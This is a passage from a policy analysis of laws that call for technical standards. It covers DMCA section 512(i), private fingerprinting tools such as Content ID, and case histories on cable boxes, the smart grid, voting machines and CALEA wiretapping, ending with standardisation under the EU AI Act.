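Commenters in the inquiry on section 512(i) also disagreed about what the statute meant. They could not tell whether "broad consensus" required a simple majority, a larger one or unanimity, or how many industries had to join. A few thought existing technologies for recognising content already qualified, but most thought nothing did.

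On 20 December 2022 the Office recommended three amendments. The first would make clear that consensus means substantial agreement, not unanimity, and only among the industries a measure directly affects, so a tool for recognising sound recordings would not need photographers' support. The second would replace "developed" with "designated", so that a measure invented by one company could qualify if owners and services later agreed on it. The third would list factors for judging whether costs are substantial, possibly including the amount of infringement on a service. A site with little infringement might then have less reason to pay to accommodate a measure.

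These changes would make an agreement easier to recognise but would give a reluctant party little reason to reach one. The Office acknowledged that the need for consensus on both sides gives groups "leverage to block the adoption" of a measure, but it left that leverage in place. A company could also keep its own technology from becoming a standard by refusing to license it to everyone.

The Office considered changing the incentives. A few commenters had suggested a milder penalty than loss of the safe harbour, or a reward for services that cooperated, but no one offered a concrete proposal. The Office rejected repealing section 512(i) as premature, since the provision had been part of the original bargain and nobody had shown that it caused harm. It also decided against having the government choose the measures, because it doubted that this would work across such a varied and fast-changing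 internet.

### The SMART Copyright Act

Tillis and Leahy had already proposed that kind of government selection in the *SMART Copyright Act of 2022*, introduced that March. The bill would have loosened the definition of standard technical measures and created a separate category of "designated technical measures" that needed no consensus. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, would have accepted petitions within a year of enactment and every three years after that, and could then have designated measures by rule, revised them or withdrawn them.

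The cost test would also have been looser. Section 512(i) excludes any measure that imposes substantial costs, but a designated measure would have failed this test only if its costs were "substantial and disproportionate". An expensive measure could therefore have passed if officials thought the expense was proportionate.

This would have supplied the default missing from the 1998 law, although the Librarian would not have had to wait for talks to fail. It might also have changed the talks, because a side that expects a regulator to favour it has little reason to compromise. The law professor Eric Goldman thought copyright owners would expect this, given what he called their "outsized influence" on the Office's procedures. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, made a similar complaint, adding that large companies could afford to return every three years while independent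 creators and non-profits could not. It also warned that services would have to use the chosen software or face statutory damages. Thirty-two organisations, companies and academics opposed the bill in a letter published by the R Street Institute.

Supporters denied that the bill was a disguised order to filter uploads. As an example of what officials might designate, Senator Thom Tillis's office cited the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) standard for photo metadata. This metadata is information stored with a picture, such as the photographer's name and the licence terms, and can help people learn whether they may use it. But the bill was not limited to this example, and critics could reasonably worry that officials would choose more intrusive measures.

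The most damaging objection came from the Copyright Office, which in 2020 had raised the possibility of having authority over these measures. By December 2022 it had concluded that giving it the power to designate them was "not viable in practice". It lacked the money and the breadth of technical expertise, and did not think any likely budget increase would be enough. The threat that a regulator will set a default rule is weak if the regulator says it cannot write one.

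The Senate bill never left the Judiciary Committee, as LegiScan's *US SB3880* (2022) records. Representatives Judy Chu and Kelly Armstrong introduced a House version on 14 December 2022, and LegiScan's *US HB9541* (2022) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee that day. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended less than three weeks later. In August 2026 the Office's web page on its study, *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512*, still presented the three amendments as recommendations to Congress and listed no document later than the December 2022 letter.

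### Content ID and other private systems

Section 512(i) produced no standards, but companies built their own copyright tools. The main technique is fingerprinting. A copyright owner supplies a reference copy of a song or video, and software extracts features such as tempo, pitch or colour and stores them in a database. When someone uploads a file, the software compares its features with those in the database. If it finds a match, the owner may be able to have the upload removed, license it or earn money from it.

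YouTube's version, Content ID, is the best known, and Public Knowledge reports that it cost over $100 million to develop. Meta offers a similar tool called Rights Manager. Smaller sites could license software from suppliers such as Audible Magic. By 2011, according to Gallo, every major copyright owner and user-generated content site used some form of fingerprinting, and YouTube was reporting that hundreds of media companies had signed up for Content ID.

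Gallo argued that such wide use already amounted to the "broad consensus" required by section 512(i). That seems too generous, because many companies can use similar products without agreeing on a specification or its terms of use. The note itself reports that the parties still disputed how to apply the technology.

Legal pressure helps explain the investment. Gallo describes the sites as trying to preserve their safe harbour at a time when copyright owners were suing them. The media company Viacom, for example, had sued YouTube, although a district court ruled for YouTube in 2010. Unlike the threat in most models of voluntary standards, these lawsuits targeted individual sites, so each site could reduce its own risk by acting alone and did not need to worry much about free-riders.

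The companies also made some agreements with one another. Gallo cites the UGC Principles, which copyright owners and some user-content sites had worked out informally, as evidence that the two sides could cooperate, but considers a broader or legally enforceable agreement nearly impossible. Many later arrangements were private deals between one platform and one group of copyright owners. The government encouraged cooperation through the 2022 consultations, and participants reported making new contacts there, but the consultations didn't produce a common text.

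Content ID fails the first of the four tests, a written standard. It is YouTube's own product, and the company has not offered it as a specification that others can build to. Fingerprinting as a technique does well on adoption, at least among large companies. It is hard to tell from outside whether those companies follow consistent practices, partly because several of them want to keep the details secret.

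There is little evidence on how effective the tools were, and the statements described here do not show how much infringement they prevented. Some participants in the consultations said that platforms where creators and services cooperated had fewer takedowns and lower costs, but the Copyright Office describes these reports as anecdotal. The Motion Picture Association, which often criticises online services, conceded that many of the larger ones had gone further than a mandate might require. Yet the Office had concluded in 2020, after years of widespread fingerprinting, that the balance Congress intended in 1998 had been "tilted askew".

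### Who is shut out

Private deals leave out people who have too little to bargain with. The Music Artists Coalition told the Office that many services offer their tools only to "select partners". One artist said that access to a large service's tool would cost more than he could expect to earn online.

Services say they restrict access because a tool that can remove or claim other people's work is open to abuse, and some reserve its strongest features for owners with a good record. The Library Copyright Alliance added that Content ID would block far more fair uses if every copyright owner had it. Fair uses are unlicensed uses that copyright law allows, such as some quotation and parody.

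These tools can harm people who upload their own work but have no access to the tools. An association of orchestras described software that wrongly matched live performances to existing recordings because it could not distinguish two performances of the same piece. The software triggered copyright claims and disrupted livestreams, even though the music was in the public domain and anyone was free to play it.

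Small platforms face a different barrier, since they cannot spend what YouTube spent. A standard under section 512(i) would have had to be open to everyone on reasonable terms and cheap enough for services to accommodate. The private route produced working technology much sooner but did not guarantee this access.

### Two explanations for the missing standard

Copyright owners say that services benefited from not agreeing on a standard. While no standard exists, a service meets the condition automatically because it has nothing to accommodate. Once one exists, a service that fails to accommodate it could lose the whole safe harbour. Tillis's office argued that section 512(i) therefore discourages the cooperation it was meant to bring about. ITIF's *Why the SMART Copyright Act Is a Smart Idea* (2022) argued that the bill would give services an incentive to cooperate.

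The incentive is real, and the war-of-attrition model would predict it for a party that prefers the status quo. The private systems add some support. Services that spent heavily on recognising copyrighted works were evidently willing and able to use such technology, but they had reason to avoid the legal risk that a formal standard would have added and the obligation to deal with everyone on similar terms.

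There is less evidence that services blocked anything. The claim comes mostly from copyright owners, and neither of the Office's letters identifies a proposal that services voted down. The moderated discussions in 2022 don't settle the matter either, because they were held under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals. Large copyright owners had also obtained much of what they needed through private deals, which may have weakened their own interest in a common standard.

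At least five commenters, including the Association of American Publishers and the Copyright Alliance, told the Office that services had an incentive to prevent a standard. They also opposed changing the rule that makes the safe harbour depend on accommodating a standard, though this rule supposedly created the incentive.

Public Knowledge considers the same history a success. In its view, no measure gained consensus, because the proposed measures were "ineffective, harmful, or unduly burdensome". Nicholas Garcia argues in *Consensus, Not Command* that the consensus rule kept impractical and costly technology from becoming compulsory.

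This argument is strong when applied to automatic filters. The orchestras' experience shows the kind of error that filters make, and several commenters pointed out that software cannot judge fair use. Gallo describes a 2009 decision by a federal court in California on whether a video site should have closed the accounts of users whose uploads Audible Magic's software had flagged. The court found that the software helped identify infringing material but was not reliable enough to justify closing an account, partly because the site could not check the supplier's database. A law requiring every site to use such software would have spread these errors to sites where infringement was rare.

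But the consensus rule did not stop filtering on the largest platforms, where private tools made the same kinds of mistakes. At most, it protected smaller services and their users from having to accept those mistakes. There is also little sign that the two sides ever met to evaluate a candidate, so it is hard to attribute the rule's effects to careful judgement. Without any evaluation, the rule would have blocked good proposals as well as bad ones.

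Photo metadata is a better test of this second explanation than filtering, because software can preserve a photographer's name without deciding whether a use is lawful. If the rule blocked only harmful or costly measures, a standard for preserving metadata should have had a good chance. Written formats already existed, and one participant called the loss of metadata the greatest single problem for visual artists. Sites do have some legitimate reasons to strip metadata, such as making pages load faster and protecting privacy by hiding where a picture was taken. A standard could have kept the owner's name and dropped the location, but nobody was responsible for getting photographers and platforms to agree on this.

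Other critics doubt that the missing standards matter much. The Library Copyright Alliance argued that other parts of the DMCA already gave copyright owners strong protection by prohibiting people from breaking digital locks and tampering with copyright information. Goldman called the issue "functionally irrelevant" because copyright owners now rarely sue the hosting services that the safe harbour covers. This may be true for large companies with private deals, though the safe harbour itself could be one reason they seldom sue. It is less convincing for the artists who told the Office that they couldn't access any effective tool.

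Record labels, music publishers, streaming services and royalty-collecting societies did develop shared metadata formats, through an organisation called DDEX. They all needed to exchange information about the same songs, so each had something to gain from a common format, and none gained a legal advantage by refusing to agree. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, cited DDEX to the Copyright Office as an example of a process used across the music industry, but conceded that it was "not a multi-industry process" of the kind section 512(i) requires.

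## Case histories: four other US laws that called for technical standards

Four other federal laws, on cable boxes, the electricity grid, voting machines and wiretapping, each had at least some of what section 512(i) of the copyright statute lacked. They differed in what happened when the parties disagreed. Only the wiretapping law both put a duty on firms whether or not a standard existed and let anyone dissatisfied with the standard take it to a regulator.

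### Cable boxes

Most American cable subscribers used to rent a set-top box from their cable company. Since 1996, section 629 of the Communications Act has required the FCC to promote a retail market in such devices. The technical obstacle is security, because the box has to decrypt programmes that only paying customers may watch. An earlier solution was the CableCARD, a security card that customers could get from the cable company and plug into a device bought in a shop. To make sure the cards worked well, the FCC planned to bar cable companies from building security into their own boxes, but it kept postponing the ban. The FCC (2005) described an extension to July 2006, while the cable and electronics industries worked on technical standards.

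Congress repealed the ban in December 2014 through a satellite television law known as STELAR, according to CableLabs' *Downloadable Security and the Future of CableCARDs* (2015). To find a replacement, Section 106(d) of the law required the FCC's chairman to convene technical experts from a wide range of interests, who would recommend standards for a system in which a device downloads its security software. The FCC's *Media Bureau Seeks Comment on DSTAC Report* (2015) says the system had to be uniform, neutral between technologies and "not unduly burdensome". Their report was due within nine months.

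The FCC set up the Downloadable Security Technology Advisory Committee (DSTAC), which gathered requirements from film and television companies, pay-TV operators, electronics firms, equipment makers and consumers. The committee heard 50 presentations from 33 industry experts and delivered its report on 28 August 2015, a week early. But the summary, DSTAC (2015), offered no consensus recommendation.

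The members did agree that operators should not have to rebuild their networks around one security system, and that operators should keep control of the downloaded security software. They also agreed that a retail device should connect through the internet protocol, so that it would not need a separate tuner for every kind of network.

They could not agree on who would control what viewers saw on the screen. Under one proposal, operators would supply apps for televisions, tablets and other devices, with the operators' own menus and features. Under the other, operators would supply three streams of information (what is available, what the customer has paid for, and the programmes themselves), and device makers would build their own menus. There were also two rival security designs, but one, based on web standards, could support security under both proposals. So the security question that Congress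 had asked was probably easier to settle than the commercial question of who would control the screen.

The members also disagreed about this. Some held that Congress had asked only about security, so the rest was out of scope. Others replied that a retail device limited to the operator's menus could not compete. FCC staff told the committee to develop both approaches, so the members did not have to choose between them. The committee ran out of time to assess how well other combinations of the proposals would work.

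STELAR had no backstop of its own, because it required the committee only to submit a report. The FCC could still write a rule under section 629, and in February 2016 it proposed one that would have required three information flows much like those in the second proposal. Operators and studios objected strongly. In September the chairman, Tom Wheeler, offered a version based on the operators' apps instead, but the FCC took it off that month's agenda. His successor withdrew it in January 2017.

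This case fails the first of the four tests, so the other three do not apply. The committee produced a document by the deadline but did not reach agreement. As the war-of-attrition model would predict, the side that could do without a standard had little reason to give way. Operators were already reaching subscribers through their own apps, and the repeal had freed them from an expensive rule before anyone had designed its replacement. The committee's summary does not record what each member would have accepted, though, and nine months is short for a problem that the same industries had worked on for over a decade.

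### The smart grid

A smart grid lets power stations, substations, control centres and customers' equipment exchange information. In 2007, American utilities used equipment from hundreds of suppliers, much of it with proprietary interfaces. Section 1305 of that year's Energy Independence and Security Act directed NIST to coordinate a framework of standards to make these systems work together. The Act also directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to begin a rulemaking once FERC was satisfied that NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus". The rule would adopt any standards necessary for interstate transmission and wholesale markets.

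NIST ran an open process and set up the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel to continue it. About 555 organisations were taking part by April 2011, including about 95 utilities, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Declines Rulemaking, Tosses Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Back to NIST*. NIST counted over 3,200 electric utilities in the country, so only about 3% took part, although the larger ones probably mattered more. The level of utility involvement became one of the disputed points.

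In October 2010, nearly three years after the law, NIST (2010) identified five families of standards as ready for regulators. These were existing IEC standards for communication between grid systems, including one family on cybersecurity, so NIST did not have to draft them. In *FERC Opens Docket for Smart Grid Rulemaking Proceeding* (2010), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected that hundreds of standards might eventually go through the same process.

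FERC adopted none of the five. After two technical conferences and written comments, its *Order on Smart Grid Interoperability Standards* (2011) found insufficient consensus and closed the proceeding. Commenters were "nearly unanimous" that FERC should not adopt the standards at that time. They worried about weak cybersecurity and the consequences of adopting individual standards too early. FERC agreed, noting that NIST had selected these standards before parts of its current process existed.

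FERC did not define "sufficient consensus". Its order cited concerns about security, but there was also some confusion about what adoption would do. FERC had already concluded that the law did not expand its powers over rates and reliability. Several panelists still feared that adoption would lead to enforcement by other means, according to a FERC (2011) notice. For example, a state regulator might let a utility recover the cost of new equipment from its customers only if the equipment met the standard. A utility could therefore be happy to use a specification and still oppose its adoption.

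The law let FERC act only if the parties agreed, whereas a backstop normally applies when they don't. Anyone who disliked the idea of regulation therefore had a reason to say that consensus was missing. The objections may still have been sincere. If a standard had security flaws, adopting it across the grid could have done real harm, and FERC was right to wait.

Voluntary work continued. GoGeomatics' *FERC decides not to mandate NIST smart grid standards* (2011) reports that NIST supported the order and thought a mandate unnecessary because its recommendations could guide the market. The manufacturers' association NEMA (2011) also welcomed the decision and said that some of its members already made products conforming to standards in NIST's catalogue.

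Three years later FERC considered five smart grid standards from a different body, the North American Energy Standards Board. In a single order it made most of the board's other standards mandatory but adopted these five only as guidance, according to Energy Policy Update's *FERC Order 676-H adopts NAESB standards* (2014). The trade group for large utilities and the council of regional grid operators had both asked for this. The board had written the five as optional advice, so they would have been hard to enforce anyway. FERC was evidently willing to make a private body's standards binding when their wording was suited to enforcement.

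The results on the four tests are mixed. The standards were written, though that can't be credited to the law. FERC did not adopt them, but some manufacturers did. NEMA's statement is weak evidence that firms followed them, because NEMA is an interested party and the statement includes no figure for share of sales. It also doesn't show whether the standards made the grid more reliable or cheaper to run.

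### Voting machines

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002. It created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and told it to accredit testing laboratories, certify voting systems and maintain guidelines for testing them. The law requires the EAC to have guidelines, but following them is voluntary unless state law requires it, as the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) explains.

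A Technical Guidelines Development Committee drafts the recommendations. The director of NIST chairs it, and its other fourteen members include election officials, specialists in access for disabled people, and representatives of engineering and standards organisations. The law reserves no seats for the manufacturers. The law required the committee to make its first recommendations within nine months of being appointed. The EAC adopted the first guidelines in December 2005.

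That was a fairly prompt start, but certifying machines took much longer. The EAC's full certification programme began in January 2007, according to EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). The first system certified, from MicroVote, passed in February 2009 after an independent laboratory had spent seventeen months evaluating it, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009).

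Replacing the guidelines was harder still. The committee recommended a complete rewrite in 2007, but the EAC never adopted it. From the end of 2010 until early 2015, the EAC had too few commissioners to adopt anything. It approved a modest revision, version 1.1, soon after regaining a quorum, but it was still certifying new systems to the 2005 guidelines twelve years after their adoption (EAC, 2017).

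On 10 February 2021, the commissioners unanimously adopted version 2.0, which had stronger cybersecurity and accessibility requirements. The first machine certified to it was Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, on 7 July 2025 according to Hart InterCivic (2025). That was almost four years and five months after version 2.0 was adopted, over ten years after version 1.1, and more than nineteen years after the first guidelines.

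Before voters could use the machine, states had to certify it themselves, find the money to buy it, and train staff. By April 2026, six states had certified it, according to Hart InterCivic (2026).

The text was finished by 2021, so the delay after that did not come from a deadlocked committee. Manufacturers still had to design machines to meet the new version and get them through testing, and at first they could submit new systems under the old one. The EAC (2023) ended that option on 15 November 2023, except for limited changes to certified systems. The first certification under version 2.0 followed about twenty months later. Older machines kept their certification, so the cut-off put much less pressure on companies content to maintain an old design than on those that wanted to sell a new one.

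There was no fallback for periods when the commission lacked a quorum or when no machine had yet met a new version of the guidelines. In both situations, the previous guidelines remained in force. This kept elections supplied with certified equipment, which a strict cut-off might not have done, but it also meant that delay had few consequences for anyone involved. The same problem would be worse for AI, because developers replace their leading models far more often than counties replace voting machines. A seventeen-month evaluation would often finish too late to inform a decision about releasing a model.

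Voting machines do better than cable boxes and the smart grid on the four tests. The EAC has published several versions of the guidelines, and many states rely on them. In a 2024 survey cited by the EAC (2025), nearly 93% of states, territories and the District of Columbia required some form of testing and certification. About 46% of states reported using the EAC's guidelines, while others required testing to federal standards or by a federally accredited laboratory. Certification also gives better evidence of compliance than a manufacturer's word, because an outside laboratory examines the system.

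It is harder to say whether the guidelines made elections more secure. The EAC says that all certified systems remain secure, whichever version they were tested against. Election officials have good reason to reassure voters, but that statement doesn't show how much risk version 2.0 removes.

### Wiretapping

By the early 1990s, digital switching and mobile phones had made it harder for police to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of October 1994, known as CALEA, required telephone carriers to build networks that could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the authorities. The networks also had to deliver "call-identifying information", such as the number dialled, and protect communications not covered by the court order.

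CALEA set out these capabilities in general terms and left the engineering to industry. A carrier has a safe harbour if it complies with a published standard from an industry association, a standards body or the FCC. It may also use another technical solution that meets the law's requirements. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the absence of a standard does not relieve a carrier of its duty. A government agency or "any other person" can petition the FCC to set technical requirements by rule if industry fails to write a standard or if they think the existing one is deficient.

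A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association began work in early 1995, with law enforcement taking part. In 1996 the FBI sent it a description of the interface that police wanted. According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998), the subcommittee put a draft to a vote of all participants in spring 1997, under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute. Every law enforcement voter opposed the draft, and it failed. The FBI submitted a long critique and a "punch list" of missing capabilities, later reduced to nine items. For example, the FBI wanted to hear everyone on a suspect's conference call, including people on hold, and to receive a signal confirming that a wiretap was still working.

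The subcommittee made some of the changes the FBI wanted but added nothing from the punch list. It then held a second ballot under the industry association's own rules. No law enforcement agency was a member, so none could vote, and the companies approved the text unanimously. They published it in December 1997 as an interim standard, J-STD-025, a little over three years after the law and ten months before the compliance deadline.

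Both the police and their critics objected to the published standard. In March 1998 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, petitioned the FCC, arguing that the standard gave police too much information. It objected to the reporting of a mobile phone's location and to the treatment of packet communications, in which the network breaks data into small pieces. Police with permission to collect only addressing information might also receive the contents of these packets. A day later, the Justice Department and the FBI petitioned the FCC to add the nine missing capabilities. The industry association asked the FCC to decide whether the standard required too much or too little.

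In its *Third Report and Order* (1999), the FCC considered only the eleven disputed capabilities and left the rest of the industry's text unchanged. Three civil liberties organisations complained that this shielded the unchallenged parts from public scrutiny. The FCC replied that nobody had petitioned against those parts and that a narrower review would let carriers install equipment sooner. It kept the location feature in a limited form, allowed packet delivery for the time being while asking industry to study the privacy problem, and required six of the nine punch-list items.

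The manufacturers expected $916 million in revenue from the basic standard and another $414 million from the whole punch list, according to estimates reproduced in an appendix to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The six punch list items the FCC accepted made up about $334 million of the $414 million. A mobile industry association estimated that the basic standard alone would cost carriers over $4 billion. Much of this argument was therefore about who would pay, even when the parties presented it as a dispute over what the law meant.

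Industry appealed, and in August 2000 a federal court sent four of the six capabilities back to the FCC because the agency had not explained its reasoning. In April 2002, four years after the petitions and seven and a half years after the law, the FCC reaffirmed all six and set a deadline of 30 June that year. The general compliance date had also slipped from October 1998 to June 2000 because carriers could not yet buy suitable equipment. It slipped further as the FCC granted extensions to individual carriers.

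Compliance was uneven. The Inspector General's 2006 audit reports that the government had spent about $450 million on software licences for carriers. Yet the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10–20% of their wireline switches, which route calls on the fixed telephone network. For wireless switches, the estimate was about 50% of those installed before 1995 and 90% of newer ones. The auditors could not verify these figures, because carriers did not have to report compliance and even the FCC did not know how many carriers there were.

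The auditors named the long fight over standards as the main reason for the wireline delay, but their interviews with five wireline carriers suggest that money mattered at least as much. The carriers reported that all the switches they had installed since 1995 complied, but only 39% of their older ones did. CALEA treated the older equipment as compliant unless the government paid for the upgrade, and several carriers said they were waiting for that payment. The standards dispute affected both old and new switches, so it cannot easily explain such a large difference, although older switches may also have been harder to modify.

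There is little evidence on whether the standard helped the police. In an earlier audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), the Inspector General asked the FBI how often missing capabilities had prevented surveillance. The FBI had no figures. It pointed to the minutes of a law enforcement forum, but the auditors found no significant mention of the problem in them. Surveillance did continue, with police installing 1,024 ordinary wiretaps in 1995 and 1,273 in 2002, but the auditors had no record of wiretaps that police gave up on because a carrier's equipment could not support them.

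CALEA clearly passes the first test and passes the second reasonably well, since industry approved the standard and manufacturers built products to it. But carriers followed the standard late and unevenly, and its effect is unknown.

### Whether the backstop explains the difference

The order of events only partly supports the view that industry wrote a wiretapping standard because the FCC would otherwise have written one. The process that gave both industry and the police a vote failed in 1997, even though the FCC could have written a standard itself. It produced a text only after the industry association held a ballot without the police.

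Industry could draft a standard without law enforcement's consent because CALEA called only for a standard from an industry association or standards body. Under section 512(i), neither copyright owners nor service providers could write the standard alone. Industry's freedom to draft without consent is a better explanation for J-STD-025's publication than the FCC's power.

Carriers also needed a reason to use that power, and they had one because they faced a deadline for meeting a legal duty. Without a standard, each carrier would have had to guess how to comply. In terms of the war-of-attrition model, the industry gained little from having no standard. Online services had the opposite incentive under section 512(i).

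The FCC's role as a backstop mattered more after the standard was published. Without it, industry would have written its own safe harbour, and the police would have had to persuade a court or Congress to change it. Instead, both the FBI and its civil liberties critics could take specific objections to the FCC, which could settle them without reopening the parts everyone accepted. The FCC even left much of the drafting to the industry association, which had more engineering experience.

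However, the prospect of an FCC decision may also have made the parties less willing to compromise. In July 1997, while the standard was still in draft, a mobile industry association declared the talks deadlocked and asked the FCC to adopt the industry's text. The FBI, too, could hope to get more from the FCC than from the companies. This fits the model's prediction for talks in which neither side knows whom the regulator will favour. CALEA set no deadline for the FCC's decision, and the parties waited a long time for it.

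The cable case shows that a regulator's power to write a rule is not enough. The FCC had that power, as it did under CALEA, but it could drop its proposal without leaving any cable operator in breach of a duty. Under CALEA the carriers' duty continued, and the FCC read the law as requiring it to resolve disputes that petitioners brought. Still, it acted only when asked. When the FCC extended CALEA to broadband and internet telephony, its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* left the standards to industry bodies unless someone filed a petition.

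| | Cable boxes | Smart grid | Voting machines | Wiretapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of law | 2014 | 2007 | 2002 | 1994 |
| Deadline | Report due in nine months | None for reaching consensus | Nine months for the first recommendations, none for later versions | Carriers to comply by October 1998, with or without a standard |
| Result | Rival proposals in August 2015 | Five existing families proposed in 2010, declined in 2011 | Guidelines in 2005, 2015 and 2021 | Industry standard in 1997, disputes settled in 2002 |
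| Backstop | FCC could write a rule, but dropped it | FERC could act only after consensus | None; older guidelines stayed in force | FCC settled disputes on petition |
| Written? | No | Yes, mostly before the process began | Yes | Yes |
| Adopted? | Does not arise | By some manufacturers, not by FERC | By about 46% of states in 2024 | Yes, by industry |
| Followed? | Does not arise | No independent figures | Laboratories test each certified system | Late and unevenly |
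| Effective? | Does not arise | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The pattern fits the prediction that a law works better when the parties who could block a standard are worse off without one. But we cannot tell from four cases whether that was the cause, because CALEA was unusual in other ways. Telephone companies had been required by law to help with wiretaps since 1970, Congress provided about $500 million, and the police could describe in detail what they wanted the equipment to do. An AI law with the same backstop might do worse if nobody could yet specify a good test.

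### Why famous failures mislead

These four laws are useful for comparing backstops, but they are not a random sample. They left long public records because people fought over them or waited years for results. A law would attract few hearings, audits or articles if its standard appeared on time and firms followed it without complaint.

Suppose that 100 laws call for technical standards and 20 of them fail. If half the failures become well known but only 5% of the successes do, a researcher looking for examples will find ten failures and four successes. The apparent failure rate is 71%, although the true rate is 20%. In general, if a share *f* of laws fail, and failures and successes become known with probabilities *a* and *b*, the apparent rate is

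*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

This equals *f* only when *a* and *b* are equal. Adding famous cases makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate, because they come from the same biased pool.

Some failures may also go unnoticed. A law can tell an agency to encourage a standard, and the agency can do nothing without anyone caring enough to complain. Missing such cases would make the failure rate look too low. The rate is still more likely to be overstated than understated, but the size of the bias is unknown.

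Even a complete list of mandates would not show whether the voluntary route works better. Legislators rarely need to order a standard that firms would gladly write themselves, so mandates may start with harder problems. Everyone involved in the shared music metadata described earlier was willing to take part, whereas the cable committee had to deal with companies competing for control of the viewer's screen. Anyone comparing the two would mistake a difference in the problems for a difference in the methods. Voluntary talks that end without a standard are also especially easy to miss, since no statute records that anyone expected a result.

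A fairer study would include every law of this kind passed in a given period, set the tests for success in advance and follow each law for the same number of years. It would also look for voluntary efforts on similar problems, including abandoned ones, and report the four tests separately, because the count of successes depends on the test. Three of these four laws count as successes if a published standard is enough, or two if the smart grid's existing standards are excluded. None counts if success requires evidence that the standard reduced the harm it addressed.

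## Case history: two European processes under the AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 allows a closer comparison than laws on different subjects do. At about the same time, the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversaw two attempts to turn the Act's general duties into detailed instructions. It asked standards bodies to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also organised the drafting of a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Code took a little over nine months. The first harmonised standard took more than three years, and the rest were still unfinished in October 2026.

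### What articles 40 and 41 provide

Article 40 gives harmonised standards their presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

For example, the Act requires the company that sells the software for screening job applicants to use training data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative". If a cited standard explains how to check this, the company can follow it, and an authority that is still dissatisfied has to prove that the data fall short. Without such a standard, the company has the same duty but must work out for itself what "sufficiently" means and be ready to defend its answer.

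Article 41 of the Act, as passed in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected soon. Following a common specification brings the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard, and a company that chooses another method must show that it is at least as good. The Commission doesn't have to use this power, and the law sets no date by which it must decide.

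The request, known as M/593, went to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, two years earlier. The work covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Experts from organisations in more than 20 countries take part, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat.

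A draft normally goes from a working group to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers and do not vote or draft.

The Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it. It checks that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others can reproduce the tests. These criteria are demanding for AI, and the International Network's guidance on evaluations would probably fail them because it leaves many details to evaluators.

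### The deadlines and what came of them

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission issues request M/593, with delivery due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds many problems |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends the request and extends the deadline |
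| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, and a new law postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

Official sources give different dates for the second deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, puts it at August 2025 and reports that the committee missed it. The secretariat's slides give August 2026. If the later date is correct, JTC 21 met the deadline for one standard and missed it for the others.

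That one standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, whatever their sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. That was more than three years after the request and about fifteen months after the original deadline. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from December, reports that it was the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity it brings covers only article 17, on quality management, so a company that follows the standard gets no presumption that its system is accurate or its data representative.

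The committee's total output is much larger by the count of Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, which lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and another 35 in development. The published documents it names include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The risk management standard, which matters more for safety, was still among the drafts. DIN, the German standards body, had issued a version of it in June 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

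### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened when the duties for many high-risk systems were less than ten months away. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they told JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft then went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the standard's next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

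The Commission then also agreed to run its quality checks before the public enquiry, and the committee adopted a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The confederation (ETUC) leads the committee's work on including a wider range of participants.

The main objection to the package is that it makes late criticism less useful. Suppose a consumer group notices during the enquiry that a draft lets companies test for bias on too few people. If most national bodies are content with the draft, the boards can publish it unchanged and leave the correction for later. By then, companies may have built their procedures around the first version and will resist changing them. Limiting the drafting group to active members also favours organisations that can afford to send someone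 to every meeting.

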